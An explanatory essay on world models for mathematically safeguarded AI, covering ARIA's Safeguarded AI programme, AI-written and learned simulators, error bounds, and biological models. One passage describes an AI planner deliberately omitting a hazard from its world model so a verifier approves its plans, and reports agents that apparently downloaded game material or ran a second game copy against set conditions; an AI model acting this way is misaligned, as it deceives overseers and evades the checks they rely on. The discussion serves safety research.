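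Liell-Cock and Staton want two ordinary rules of programming to hold. Swapping two unrelated draws should make no difference, and neither should moving a draw that begins both branches ahead of the branching. With unnamed draws, these rules imply that the two programs are equal, even though the programs allow different outcomes. They solve this by naming each unknown choice, so that two draws with the same name always agree.

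For the machine with thick or thin oil, using one named choice for both stages lowers the bound on the chance of a fault from 19 per cent to about 11. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that their way of joining programs always gives bounds at least as tight as the usual one. They also prove that adding further equations to the theory would either equate programs that allow different outcomes or break the composition. But twenty named yes-or-no choices have about a million combined settings, and the paper's language is deliberately tiny, without loops or recursion.

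### Models that people have built

The best-known tools come from the Topos Institute, a research organisation for applied category theory, and its partners. AlgebraicJulia is a collection of programming libraries, and CatColab is a web application for drawing models that software can simulate or search for feedback loops. CatColab's published examples include a simple epidemic, swirling fluids and the effects of a cap-and-trade scheme. The institute lists combining models, including models in different formal languages, as a feature of future versions of CatColab.

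Epidemiologists have used these methods most. Baez, Li and colleagues (2022) describe disease models in StockFlow.jl, a library in which each box is a group of people and each arrow is a flow between groups. The software can turn one diagram into differential equations or into a simpler chart of what influences what. Users can join diagrams at the boxes they share, or split a model by age. For example, splitting a model of susceptible, infected and recovered people into four age bands gives 12 groups. The Topos Institute's *Categories for Epidemiology* (2023) describes a companion program, ModelCollab, whose users don't need to know category theory. In *ACT for Public Health*, Baez (2025) reports that students have since drawn public-health diagrams in CatColab.

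In *Why build a categorical model?*, Hosgood (2026) describes redrawing a published model of how the body responds to a respiratory virus. The model has six equations, for the virus, healthy cells, infected cells and three parts of the immune system. In these equations, infected cells die, release virus and release interferon, a protein that interferes with infection. The equations are the same whether these three terms belong to one process or to separate ones.

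The distinction matters when predicting the effect of an intervention. A drug that keeps infected cells alive stops them from releasing virus if they release it only when they die, but gives them longer to release it if they do so throughout their lives. To draw the diagram, the modeller has to choose between these two assumptions.

Hosgood also lists his own mistakes, such as arrows between the wrong boxes, swapped parameters and a box misspelt "inteferon" beside the correct one. He caught a missing term by counting the boxes and the terms in the equations. Two parts of his final diagram still didn't fit the notation. Software that derives the equations from the diagram would prevent some of these errors, but it can't show that the six equations describe a real patient.

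Physical models are at an earlier stage. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) builds a model from two parts, one for surface water and one for plants. The parts share two variables, so the water the plants take up appears as a loss in one equation and as growth in the other. In July, CatColab stored such models without checking their types, because the mathematics for checking them was unfinished.

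### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds much of this theory. It has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

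Ammann's programme lists 22 theory projects, including ones led by Capucci, Myers, Staton and Kosoy. Their joint task is to define languages that can soundly over-approximate a wide range of domains. In the most ambitious version, which Ammann compares to the relational model behind modern databases, people could write differential equations, Markov processes and other kinds of model in one framework and combine them.

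The programme also planned to train AI systems to use these languages and to try the results in practice. In April 2025, ARIA (2025) was preparing to give one organisation an £18 million grant for the machine learning. That month, nine teams began work on applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one team would coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid, and another would check AI systems that run business processes.

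ARIA cancelled the machine-learning grant later that year. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities without a dedicated team. He says he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools, and Dalrymple later became an adviser while Ammann took over as director.

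ARIA also dropped the second phase of the applications. Existing projects could finish, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply industry and modelled its supply chains. Ammann gives two main reasons for turning to cybersecurity: the need there is urgent, and the hope that companies might keep high-risk AI off the open market had proved false.

In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. She cites an American programme in which verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. A funding call opened on 4 September 2026 for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. Ammann says a separate team will try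 to break each system.

The change of plan is only weak evidence that sound world models of grids or supply chains are impossible, because none of the stated reasons is that somebody tried to build one and failed. But it also removes what would have been the best test of whether they are possible. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can greatly reduce the work of proving things about software. It would show much less about grids and hospitals, because a firewall's surroundings consist largely of other software with documented behaviour.

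The May thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. But Ammann writes that for climate, epidemics, ecology and the economy, modellers may have to shift the target of verification "from correctness to consistency". A model is consistent if its parts and assumptions don't contradict each other, and checking this can catch mistakes, such as Hosgood's missing term. However, one consistent model of a groundwater system can predict that pollution will reach a well in 10 years, while another predicts 20. A proof that relies on consistency alone can't show which model to believe.

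## Models written by AI and models learned as neural networks

Hosgood made several mistakes while redrawing a model with only six equations. A model of an ecosystem or the world economy would need far more, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write accurate enough models of such systems entirely by hand. An AI could write the model as a program that people can read. A neural network could instead learn to predict the system's behavior from data, but people can't easily read what it has learned.

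### From no model to every possible world

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the AI system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't read |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
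| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-written, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that somebody has proved to be sound abstractions of physical law |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The causal models at levels 2 and 3 give the probability of each effect for given causes, so they can predict what happens when somebody intervenes. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI-written programs could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

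Levels 0 and 5 use no world model. At level 0, the AI system relies on assumptions that nobody has written down. At level 5, the proof makes no assumptions about the world, so a false one can't invalidate it. For example, a mathematician can prove from a timer's program that the timer never commands more than nine minutes of heating, whatever happens in the tank.

Few claims about outcomes hold in every possible world. The claim that the water stays below 50 °C, for example, is false in a world where the building is on fire. An engineer could instead prove that the water stays below 50 °C *if* it starts at 20 °C and warms by at most 3 degrees a minute for nine minutes, which is true in every possible world. But this only moves the model into the specification, and somebody still has to check the heating rate.

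The ranking describes what each method could achieve, so a particular model can be better or worse than its level suggests. For example, an unreadable simulator with a reliable error bound may support a proof better than a readable model whose auditors didn't notice that it omits the tank's circulation pump.

### Writing a model and repairing it

WorldCoder, a system from 2024, has a language model write a Python program that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. The agent plans with the program and then acts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the agent sends any wrong predictions back to the language model and asks for a better program. For the heated tank, the first program might add 2 degrees a minute. On a day with high mains voltage, the tank would heat faster than that, and the language model might add a rule that uses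 3 degrees on such days.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that WorldCoder's programs have to be optimistic as well as consistent with the data. Roughly, a program should treat the goal as reachable until the agent learns otherwise. That helps an agent explore a game, but a safety proof has to assume harm is possible until evidence rules it out.

WorldCoder also assumes that each action has only one possible result. *CASSANDRA* (2026) adapted it to a simulated business with random events, and used it only for the variables that don't involve chance. Its best program explained 86.7 per cent of the recorded steps, and further repairs didn't improve it.

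In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones, each for one rule, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". A language model proposes the programs from short stretches of recorded play. An optimiser gives each program i a weight θᵢ, choosing the weights that make the recorded play most probable, and the system deletes programs with very low weights. The agent then plays, records more data and repeats the process. The probability of an observation o is proportional to a product over the programs:

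p(o) ∝ p₁(o)^θ₁ × p₂(o)^θ₂ × …

Suppose one program, with a weight of 1, gives a monster a 90 per cent chance of moving left rather than right, and another, with a weight of 0.5, gives it a 20 per cent chance. Raising each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplying the results gives about 0.40 for left and 0.09 for right. Dividing 0.40 by the sum of the two gives a combined chance of moving left of about 82 per cent.

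Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari games, starting from less than a minute of recorded play for each. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their PoE-World agent collected the first key and scored 100 points. An agent that planned with WorldCoder's program scored nothing, and so did a standard trial-and-error learner after 20 million steps. In *Pong*, the PoE-World agent lost by about 12 points and the WorldCoder agent by 17, but the trial-and-error learner eventually won by 17. The comparison therefore favours written programs mainly when data are scarce. The researchers also had to adjust the object-detection software by hand for each game.

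The PoE-World program for *Montezuma's Revenge* has more than 4,000 lines and predicted the next frame exactly in 31 per cent of random test frames, against 10 per cent for WorldCoder's program. It tends to allow more futures than the game does, which is a safer error for a safety proof than allowing too few. To make planning easier, the researchers added learned constraints that exclude "physically impossible" scenes, and the agent's successes rose from two in nine attempts to five in nine. But a constraint learned from so little play could exclude something that can happen in the game, so a verifier would need separate evidence for it.

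Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave their system even less help in *One Life to Learn*. A language model explored a survival game with random events, for a single episode and without goals or rewards. The system then wrote small laws from the record and weighted them. In tests with 7 to 11 candidate next states, it ranked the true one first 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent for PoE-World's weighting method and 8.5 per cent for random scoring. The system still picked the better of two plans in all three planning tests, but that takes much less accuracy than a safety proof does.

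### Do stronger models need the program?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games whose rules the player has to work out. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had an AI agent write a Python model of each game as it played. The agent checked the program by replaying its earlier moves in it and comparing the predicted pictures with the recorded ones cell by cell. It then simplified the program and planned with it. A separate tool stopped a plan at the first wrong prediction, much as a runtime monitor would.

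Rodionov (2026) later separated these ingredients in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. One version of the agent kept only written notes about the rules. The others added, in turn, requirements to maintain a program, simplify it, and check it by replay. Scores range from 0 to 100 and reward agents for finishing levels in as few moves as a human.

| Model and reasoning effort | Notes | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
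|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 41 | 45 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59 | 51 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73 | 70 | 73 | 75 |

The version with replay checks always came first, but it used far more computation and its lead was sometimes very small. Each figure comes from one attempt at 25 public games, so small differences may be luck. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent that kept only notes finished every level with 41 per cent fewer moves than the human baseline. That model came out after the games were public and may have learned about them in training.

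The program is still needed for safety even though the agents succeeded with notes, because a verifier can't compute with notes. But their success removes one incentive to write programs, since capable agents may plan well without them. Rodionov also points out that a successful replay shows only that the program is consistent with the moves already made.

### AI-written models in science

In the newest study of scientific simulators, *SimAuthor*, Wang, Piao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs that imitate heart sounds, breathing sounds, pulse readings and electrocardiograms for six conditions. The model revised its programs over 100 attempts per condition, guided by 37 to 96 real recordings. Such simulators can't be checked with an exact test, so a scorer compared the statistics of simulated and real recordings. The first programs scored between 0.14 and 0.36 out of 1,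 and the best programs at the end between 0.56 and 0.74.

Wang and colleagues then rescored the chosen programs for four conditions using neural networks that had played no part in the search. Three programs scored higher than the ones the search had started from. For the fourth condition, a hole in the wall between the heart's lower chambers, the program chosen using the original score got 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the starting program, even though another program from the search scored 0.79.

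The simulators are still useful. Adding 300 simulated electrocardiograms to a classifier's training data improved its detection of two rare conditions in recordings from another database, though it made almost no difference on the original database. Most of the improvement in the simulators' scores came from changes to their structure rather than their numerical settings, so people can inspect what changed. But different mechanisms can produce the same statistics, as with the groundwater models that fit the same well records.

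AI-written models can also forecast well. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) report that their system wrote 14 models that beat the US government's combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions. However, the system searched for programs with a high accuracy score, and a model can score well overall but still fail at the start of a wave.

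Other agents set up existing simulators. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) lists examples for fluid flow, molecules, mechanical structures and underground reservoirs. This is a safer use of AI where the equations have a track record, because engineers can catch many mistakes in the mesh or the time steps with ordinary numerical verification. However, *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested twelve frontier models on 97 scientific workflows with fixed goals and inputs, and found that they often made substantial progress but were far from completing the work reliably.

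### What people still have to check

An AI-written program for the tank may match every record and still assume that the pump adds no heat. People have to decide whether such assumptions are acceptable, which variables the specification needs, and under what conditions the program applies. Omissions are harder to find than wrong lines because a reviewer has no line to check. The method of Khan and colleagues makes some omissions inevitable, because it proposes a law only when something changes between two recorded states. It therefore produces no law for a danger that never occurred during the episode.

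Engineers can estimate how many omissions a review misses by first deleting some rules on purpose. Suppose they delete 20 rules from a program, and the reviewers notice 16 of those deletions and also find 8 real omissions. If real omissions are as easy to notice as the deliberate ones, there were about 10 real omissions and about 2 remain. If they are harder to notice, more remain.

The author of the model may also make the same mistakes as the system the model is supposed to check. If an AI planner overlooks the pump's heat and the same AI writes the model, the model will probably omit the heat too, and the verifier will then approve the planner's mistake. A model from a separate system is less likely to omit it, though systems from different companies may share mistakes because they learned from the same textbooks and websites.

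An AI system that wants its plans approved would be a more serious problem, because it could know about the pump and deliberately leave it out. It would need to omit only one rule among thousands, and it could choose one whose absence reviewers were unlikely to notice. Rodionov's early experiments show milder misbehaviour. One agent appears to have identified its game and downloaded material about it, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves. Neither falsified its model, but both got around the conditions set for building it.

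People can reduce this risk by drawing up the list of hazards themselves and by having a separate system write the model before anyone proposes a plan. They can also check each plan against models from several systems, so that if one system deliberately omits a hazard, another's model may still cover it.

### Simulators learned from data

Weather forecasting is probably the best case for learned simulators. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from about 40 years of weather records. In forecasts of up to ten days, it was more accurate than the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Its 2024 successor, GenCast, produces many possible forecasts for up to 15 days ahead. It was more accurate than the European equivalent on 97 per cent of measures.

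These averages don't show how the networks handle weather unlike their training data. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a similar network, FourCastNet, on records from which they had removed the strongest tropical cyclones worldwide. It couldn't forecast the most extreme storms accurately. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the network forecast them there with some success, apparently because it had learned from the other basins. A learned simulator can therefore apply what it has learned to a new place, but this one failed on cyclones stronger than those in its training data.

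Piriyakulkij and colleagues mention a learned game simulator, trained on almost 100 hours of play, that sometimes predicts that the player will walk through a wall.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, so its typical error was less than 1 per cent of the spread in the positions. If that spread is ten times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, 1 per cent is about 15 million kilometres, so a network with this score could still make errors large enough to matter for a spacecraft.

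They then trained the network a little further on small new tasks whose answers depend only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and examined its predictions for the answers they had not given it. A network that relied on these quantities should give similar answers for two orbits when the quantities match. This one often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

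Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force of gravity, and used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this with five sets of solar systems and got five different formulas, one of which was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)),

where m₁ is a mass. Newton's law makes the force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. When the software analysed a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs, it found Newton's law every time.

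The network may have contained the right information, which the extra training failed to bring out. The original task also didn't require Newton's law, because the simulated planets didn't affect each other and simpler regularities in their orbits were enough. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls the reason for the failure unclear. The result is still good evidence that accurate predictions don't show that a network has learned a law that works elsewhere. However, a safety proof doesn't require the network to know Newton's law if somebody can bound its error under the conditions of use.

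### What can be proved about a network

Software can prove limits on a network's outputs over a whole range of inputs, as researchers have done for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. To turn this into a claim about the real system, engineers also have to establish a limit on how much the network's error can grow between tested inputs, as with an ordinary simulation.

Suppose a network predicts the tank's final temperature from its starting temperature. An engineer tests it at every half-degree from 15 to 25 °C and finds errors of at most 0.8 degrees. Software proves that the prediction changes by at most 1.5 degrees for each degree of starting temperature, and physics shows that the real final temperature changes by at most 1 degree. Every starting temperature in the range is within a quarter of a degree of a tested one, so the error anywhere in the range is at most 0.8 + 0.25 × 2.5, or about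 1.4 degrees. This method takes 21 tests for one input, but about 86 million for six inputs with 21 settings each.

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, needs far fewer tests and no physics, but it gives only a probability. Suppose an engineer records 99 new runs of the tank that nobody used in training the network. She ranks the network's errors by size, and the 95th smallest is 1.8 degrees. If the next run is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than 1.8 degrees. In general, for n runs and an allowed chance α of a larger error, the engineer uses the

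⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest error,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A bad network gets a wide range of error, but the guarantee holds for any network. To cover every minute of a run at once, she can rank each run by its largest error.

The guarantee requires at least 999 runs for an allowed chance of one in a thousand, and 999,999 for one in a million. The 95 per cent is an average over all conditions, so it can hide frequent failures in unusual ones, as with the COVID-19 forecasts. It is also an average over the possible sets of 99 runs. For the set that the engineer recorded, the true figure is usually between about 91 and 98 per cent.

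The most important limitation is that the old and new runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally probable. A stronger heater or a planner that chooses unusual actions breaks this assumption. Even if a cap like the quantilizer's makes the planner at most ten times as likely as the tested operators to produce any given run, the chance of an error above 1.8 degrees can rise from 5 to 50 per cent.

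As with any simulation, data alone can't set an error limit for untested conditions. If two tanks are identical except that one has a valve that opens at 55 °C, a network trained on runs below 50 °C would make the same prediction for both at 60 °C, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

### Choosing between them, and combining them

Surveys of world models tend to favour programs when people have to check the result. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes models written as code as interpretable, composable and verifiable, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes learned networks as having high fidelity but low verifiability. "Verifiable" here means that people can prove claims about the code, but such proofs don't show that the code matches the world. Reading the code can also be slow, since a reviewer covering 200 lines an hour would need 20 hours to read the 4,000-line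 program for one Atari game.

The best argument for programs is that people can correct and reuse their parts. An engineer who learns about the pump can add one line to the tank's program, whereas a network would need new data and new tests. PoE-World's rules for *Pong* also worked without a new demonstration, though less well, in a version with three balls and three opponents. A program can include the range in which it applies, and the computer can block it from running outside that range. A network produces an output for any input unless somebody adds a check.

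The best argument for neural networks is that they can be accurate where nobody knows the right equations, as with clouds in a weather forecast. A readable model that leaves out most of what happens in a cloud is easy to audit but may be too inaccurate to support a useful proof. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that interpretability and accuracy may conflict in some cases, and their main example is human behaviour.

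Engineers can get much of the benefit of both kinds of model by adding a learned correction to a readable one. Suppose a program models the tank as warming by 2 °C a minute, and tests and physics show that the true rate is always within 0.5 °C a minute of that. Water that starts at 20 °C is then at most 42.5 °C after nine minutes, so this bound doesn't prove that it stays below 41 °C.

A network then learns to use the voltage and the weather to predict the remaining difference, and in tests its predictions are within 0.1 degrees a minute of the true value. If it predicts that today's rate will be 0.2 degrees above the program's, the water reaches at most 20 + 9 × (2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 40.7 °C, and the proof succeeds. If the 0.1 limit comes from conformal prediction and holds for 99 per cent of runs, the claim about 41 °C holds with 99 per cent probability, provided that today's run is like the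 tested ones.

The 42.5 °C limit holds even if the network is wrong. If the network predicts a correction of 3 degrees a minute, the software can cut it to 0.5, and a runtime monitor can stop relying on the correction as soon as the measured warming differs from the prediction by more than 0.1. This design is only as reliable as the evidence for the 0.5 limit, and that evidence has to come from somewhere other than the network.

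Some hybrids use the readable part to guide the learning. Vafa and colleagues mention a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design, which did recover the law of gravity from orbital data. In others, such as the one in *Code World Model* (2026), a program controls what happens in a virtual world and a learned video model draws the pictures. People can read the rules of that world, but the video model needs its own error limit if a planner or monitor relies on the pictures.

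## Predictive models of living systems

A proof about a tank can rest on a fuse and the conservation of energy. Biology offers few such limits, so a proof about a living thing usually has to rest on how well a model predicts it. Accuracy doesn't simply fall with system size. Biologists predict most protein shapes very well and the effect of changing two genes in a cell badly, yet regulators accept some simulations of whole patients.

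### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape strongly affects what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In a blind test in 2020, its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom.

AlphaFold also rates its confidence at each position. When DeepMind ran it on nearly all human proteins, it rated 58 per cent of the positions as confident. Many of the others are in stretches that have no fixed shape. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray data. Many matched remarkably closely, but some with very high confidence arranged the parts of the protein incorrectly. The team recommends treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

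Knowing a protein's correct shape is not enough to predict much of its function. In sickle-cell disease, one of the 146 amino acids in a haemoglobin chain is different. The shape of a single molecule hardly changes, but when oxygen is low the altered molecules stick together in long fibres that deform the red blood cells. Someone comparing only the two shapes could easily miss the disease. AlphaFold can also fail to predict changes in shape. In 2022, Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters gave it sequences with mutations known to stop a protein from folding properly, and it predicted normal folds.

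An engineer could put a statistical limit on AlphaFold's error in predicting the shapes of new proteins that resemble the tested ones, but this would not put a limit on harm.

### A bacterium with 493 genes

The most complete simulations of a cell are of Syn3A, a bacterium from the J. Craig Venter Institute. Syn3A has little more than the genes it needs to copy its DNA, grow and divide (University of Illinois, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, 2026).

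Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) simulated eight of these cells for 20 minutes of cell time each in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*. The program moved proteins and other large molecules through the cell and let them react when they met, and it used ordinary rate equations for small molecules such as sugars. It covered more than 7,000 reactions and took 8 to 10 hours per cell. Twenty minutes is too short for the cell to grow much, and this version left out the copying of DNA. To cover the whole cycle of about 100 minutes, the team used a version that needs less computation because it treats the cell's contents as perfectly mixed.

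| Quantity | Simulated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the cell's surface to double | 97 minutes on average | Cells double in 105 minutes |
| Average half-life of the RNA copies of genes | 2.0 minutes (20-minute version), 3.4 minutes (stirred version) | About 2 minutes, in a related bacterium |
| Starting points of the chromosome per end point | At most 2 | More than 3 |

The last row shows how many rounds of DNA copying overlap. Real cells can evidently start a second round before the first has finished, but the simulated cells couldn't.

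The agreement on doubling time is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team adjusted some of the inputs. The measured amounts of two enzymes that make the cell's membrane were so low that they limited lipid production, so the team raised them to values typical of other bacteria. The team had a reason to do this, since the usual measurement is known to undercount such proteins. But the change affects the doubling time, because the simulated surface grows only as fast as the cell makes lipids and membrane proteins. The team also raised an enzyme that breaks down sugar from 227 copies to 775, based on its concentration in *E. coli*. Most of the reaction rates came from related organisms.

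The average of 97 minutes also leaves out 33 of the 207 simulated cells, which ran out of a molecule they needed to take in sugar and stopped growing. When Thornburg and colleagues put one deleted gene back into the simulation, those cells recovered. As of 2022, nobody had tested this prediction on the living bacterium. To bound the chance that a cell dies, a verifier would need to know whether the 16 per cent rate is true of real Syn3A cells or results from a flaw in the model.

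*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) extended the spatial simulation to a full cell cycle, including growth, DNA replication and division. It matches the measured ratio of replication start points to end points, which the earlier version couldn't. According to R&D World's *Scientists simulate the entire life cycle of a minimal cell in 3D*, the length of the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one, and simulating 105 minutes took six days of computing.

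The results again mix prediction with fitting. Images of real cells constrain how the simulated cell grows, and the University of Illinois describes the work as "repeatedly guided and tested against actual experimental outcomes". That is a sensible way to build a model, but it makes it hard to tell how well the simulation would predict something the team hadn't measured. A blind test would be more informative, such as simulating a gene deletion or a change of food and publishing the result before doing the experiment.

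The model also leaves out some of what happens in the cell. In 2022, biologists were unsure what 87 of Syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes (19 per cent) do. In *E. coli* the share was 38 per cent. A gene that makes no difference in a warm flask of nutrients might matter a great deal to a starving cell, so a model that omits it could match measurements from the flask and still be wrong about the starving cell.

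Modeling even so small a cell in more physical detail takes a lot of computation. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) describes a finer model of Syn3A, in which each particle represents a few atoms. To keep the computation manageable, the builders made the cell about half its real diameter, which gives it about an eighth of the real volume.

Some limits on bacteria can be calculated without a cell model. Syn3A's chromosome has 543,000 pairs of DNA letters, and each pair contains two phosphorus atoms, so every copy needs about 1.1 million phosphorus atoms. A sealed flask with 10¹⁵ phosphorus atoms, or about 0.05 micrograms, can therefore never hold more than about 920 million complete copies. This bound is as sound as the one from the tank's fuse, but it limits only the number of bacteria, and most safety questions concern what the bacteria do.

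### Changing one gene, or two

Many drugs work by turning the activity of a gene or its protein up or down, so accurately predicting how human cells respond to such changes would be valuable. Several research groups have trained large neural networks on measurements from millions of cells to make these predictions.

In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with some deliberately simple methods. One test used data from cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from all the single changes and half the pairs, then predicted the activity of thousands of genes for the remaining pairs. The simple method multiplied the two single effects, so if turning up gene A doubles the activity of gene X and turning up gene B triples it, the method predicts that turning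 up both will raise it sixfold. Every deep-learning model had a larger error than this method.

None of the models was better than a method that always predicts no change at finding gene pairs whose joint effect differs from their combined single effects. For genes not altered in the training data, the models didn't consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the training results.

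The simple method is still not good enough for safety. Some cells survive losing either of two genes but die if they lose both. For these cells, the simple method combines two negligible effects and predicts a healthy cell. A safety proof about a drug combination would have to cover such cases.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, ran a public competition that year called the Virtual Cell Challenge. The institute measured human stem cells after turning down each of 300 genes. Teams received the results for 150 of them and had to predict the rest, 100 of which decided the final ranking. The score averaged three measures, and any result worse than a simple baseline counted as zero, so a team already below the baseline on one measure lost nothing by doing even worse on it. Entrants also found that they could exploit the scoring by rescaling their predictions,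 and the institute added a prize for teams that did well on a wider set of measures.

Other results from 2025 are more favourable to deep learning. The Arc Institute reported that its model State, trained on more than 100 million altered cells, beat simple methods at a different task, predicting how a known change will affect a new kind of cell. Henry Miller and colleagues argued that several common measures barely distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one, and that deep-learning models do win on better-calibrated measures. Both groups of critics may be right, since the answer depends on the task and the measure. For a proof, though, which model wins matters less than how wrong the winner can be on an untested change, and none of this work puts a limit on that error.

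### Simulated patients

Regulators accept simulated patients for a few narrow questions. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, built at the universities of Virginia and Padua, as a substitute for animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. The simulator has 300 virtual patients, who differ in traits such as how strongly insulin lowers their blood sugar. If the software performs well on them, its developers can apply to test it on people.

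This question is easier than most in medicine because the specification mainly concerns blood sugar, which a sensor can measure every few minutes, and physiologists had already studied how it responds to food and insulin in real people. The simulator still can't replace the human trial. By the rule of three, a controller that causes no dangerously low blood sugar in 300 virtual patients probably does so in fewer than 1 per cent of patients like them. But real patients also catch flu and exercise, and the simulator includes these effects only if someone has modelled them.

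Another accepted use is to predict how one drug changes the level of another. When volunteers took the cancer drug ibrutinib with ketoconazole, which strongly blocks the enzyme that breaks ibrutinib down, their total exposure to ibrutinib rose 24-fold. For two weaker blockers, the drug's developers used a simulation, which predicted a six- to ninefold rise, and the FDA included those figures in the drug's 2013 label. The simulation predicted results between two measured cases, no blocker and a strong one, which is much safer than predicting beyond them.

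The European Medicines Agency approved a third use in 2022. Before a trial starts, a model predicts how each participant would fare without the new treatment, and the statisticians adjust the results for those predictions. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real outcomes, the trial needs about 25 per cent fewer participants. If they are worthless, the trial needs as many participants as it would without the model, but the comparison is still fair because treatment is assigned at random. This is probably the best way to use a biological model that nobody fully trusts, since errors in the model affect only the trial's efficiency.

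Regulators still normally expect trials in people before they accept that a new drug works.

### Is this DNA sequence harmless?

Laboratories and companies use machines that make DNA to order. This is essential for medical research, but someone could order a dangerous sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues include among their examples a "bioengineering agent" that verifies that a given sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. The agent needs a world model of the relationship between molecular structures and disease.

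Dickson answered that predicting precisely what a new virus would do requires a complete physical simulation of the virus and a human body over several years. He pointed to the 20-minute simulation of 2022 to show how far away that is. The full-cycle simulation that Thornburg and colleagues published in 2026 narrows the gap only slightly. It ran about 82 times slower than the living cell, and a human cell 12 micrometres across has 27,000 times the volume of a bacterium 0.4 micrometres across. If the computing time grew in proportion to volume, simulating one day in the life of one human cell would take about 6,000 years on the same equipment. Faster computers will help, but the simulation would also need reaction rates that nobody has measured.

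In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". One reason he gives is the recent discovery of RNA in the human gut that folds itself into rectangles and has no known purpose.

A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he was attacking a stronger claim than the one proposed, and quoted a passage about DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. That passage, from Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, does make a narrow claim. But the example from Dalrymple and colleagues has a broad specification, which is to reject any sequence that could be used to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health. The commenter's objection therefore holds for the first paper but not the second.

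Proving that a sequence is harmless requires an upper limit on the harm from every use of it, in every kind of body. Dickson overstates what this takes, because an upper limit doesn't require an exact simulation. Ammann proposes a narrower test, for proteins that could help a virus enter a human cell, which needs no model of the whole body. But the test needs a prediction method that never misses such a protein, and the evidence on protein function and gene changes gives no reason to expect one soon. The test also covers only one route to harm.

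A further problem with a statistical version of the broad claim is that a model wrong about only one harmful sequence in a million still gives little protection against somebody looking for the exceptions. The same problem arises when a planner searches its world model for errors.

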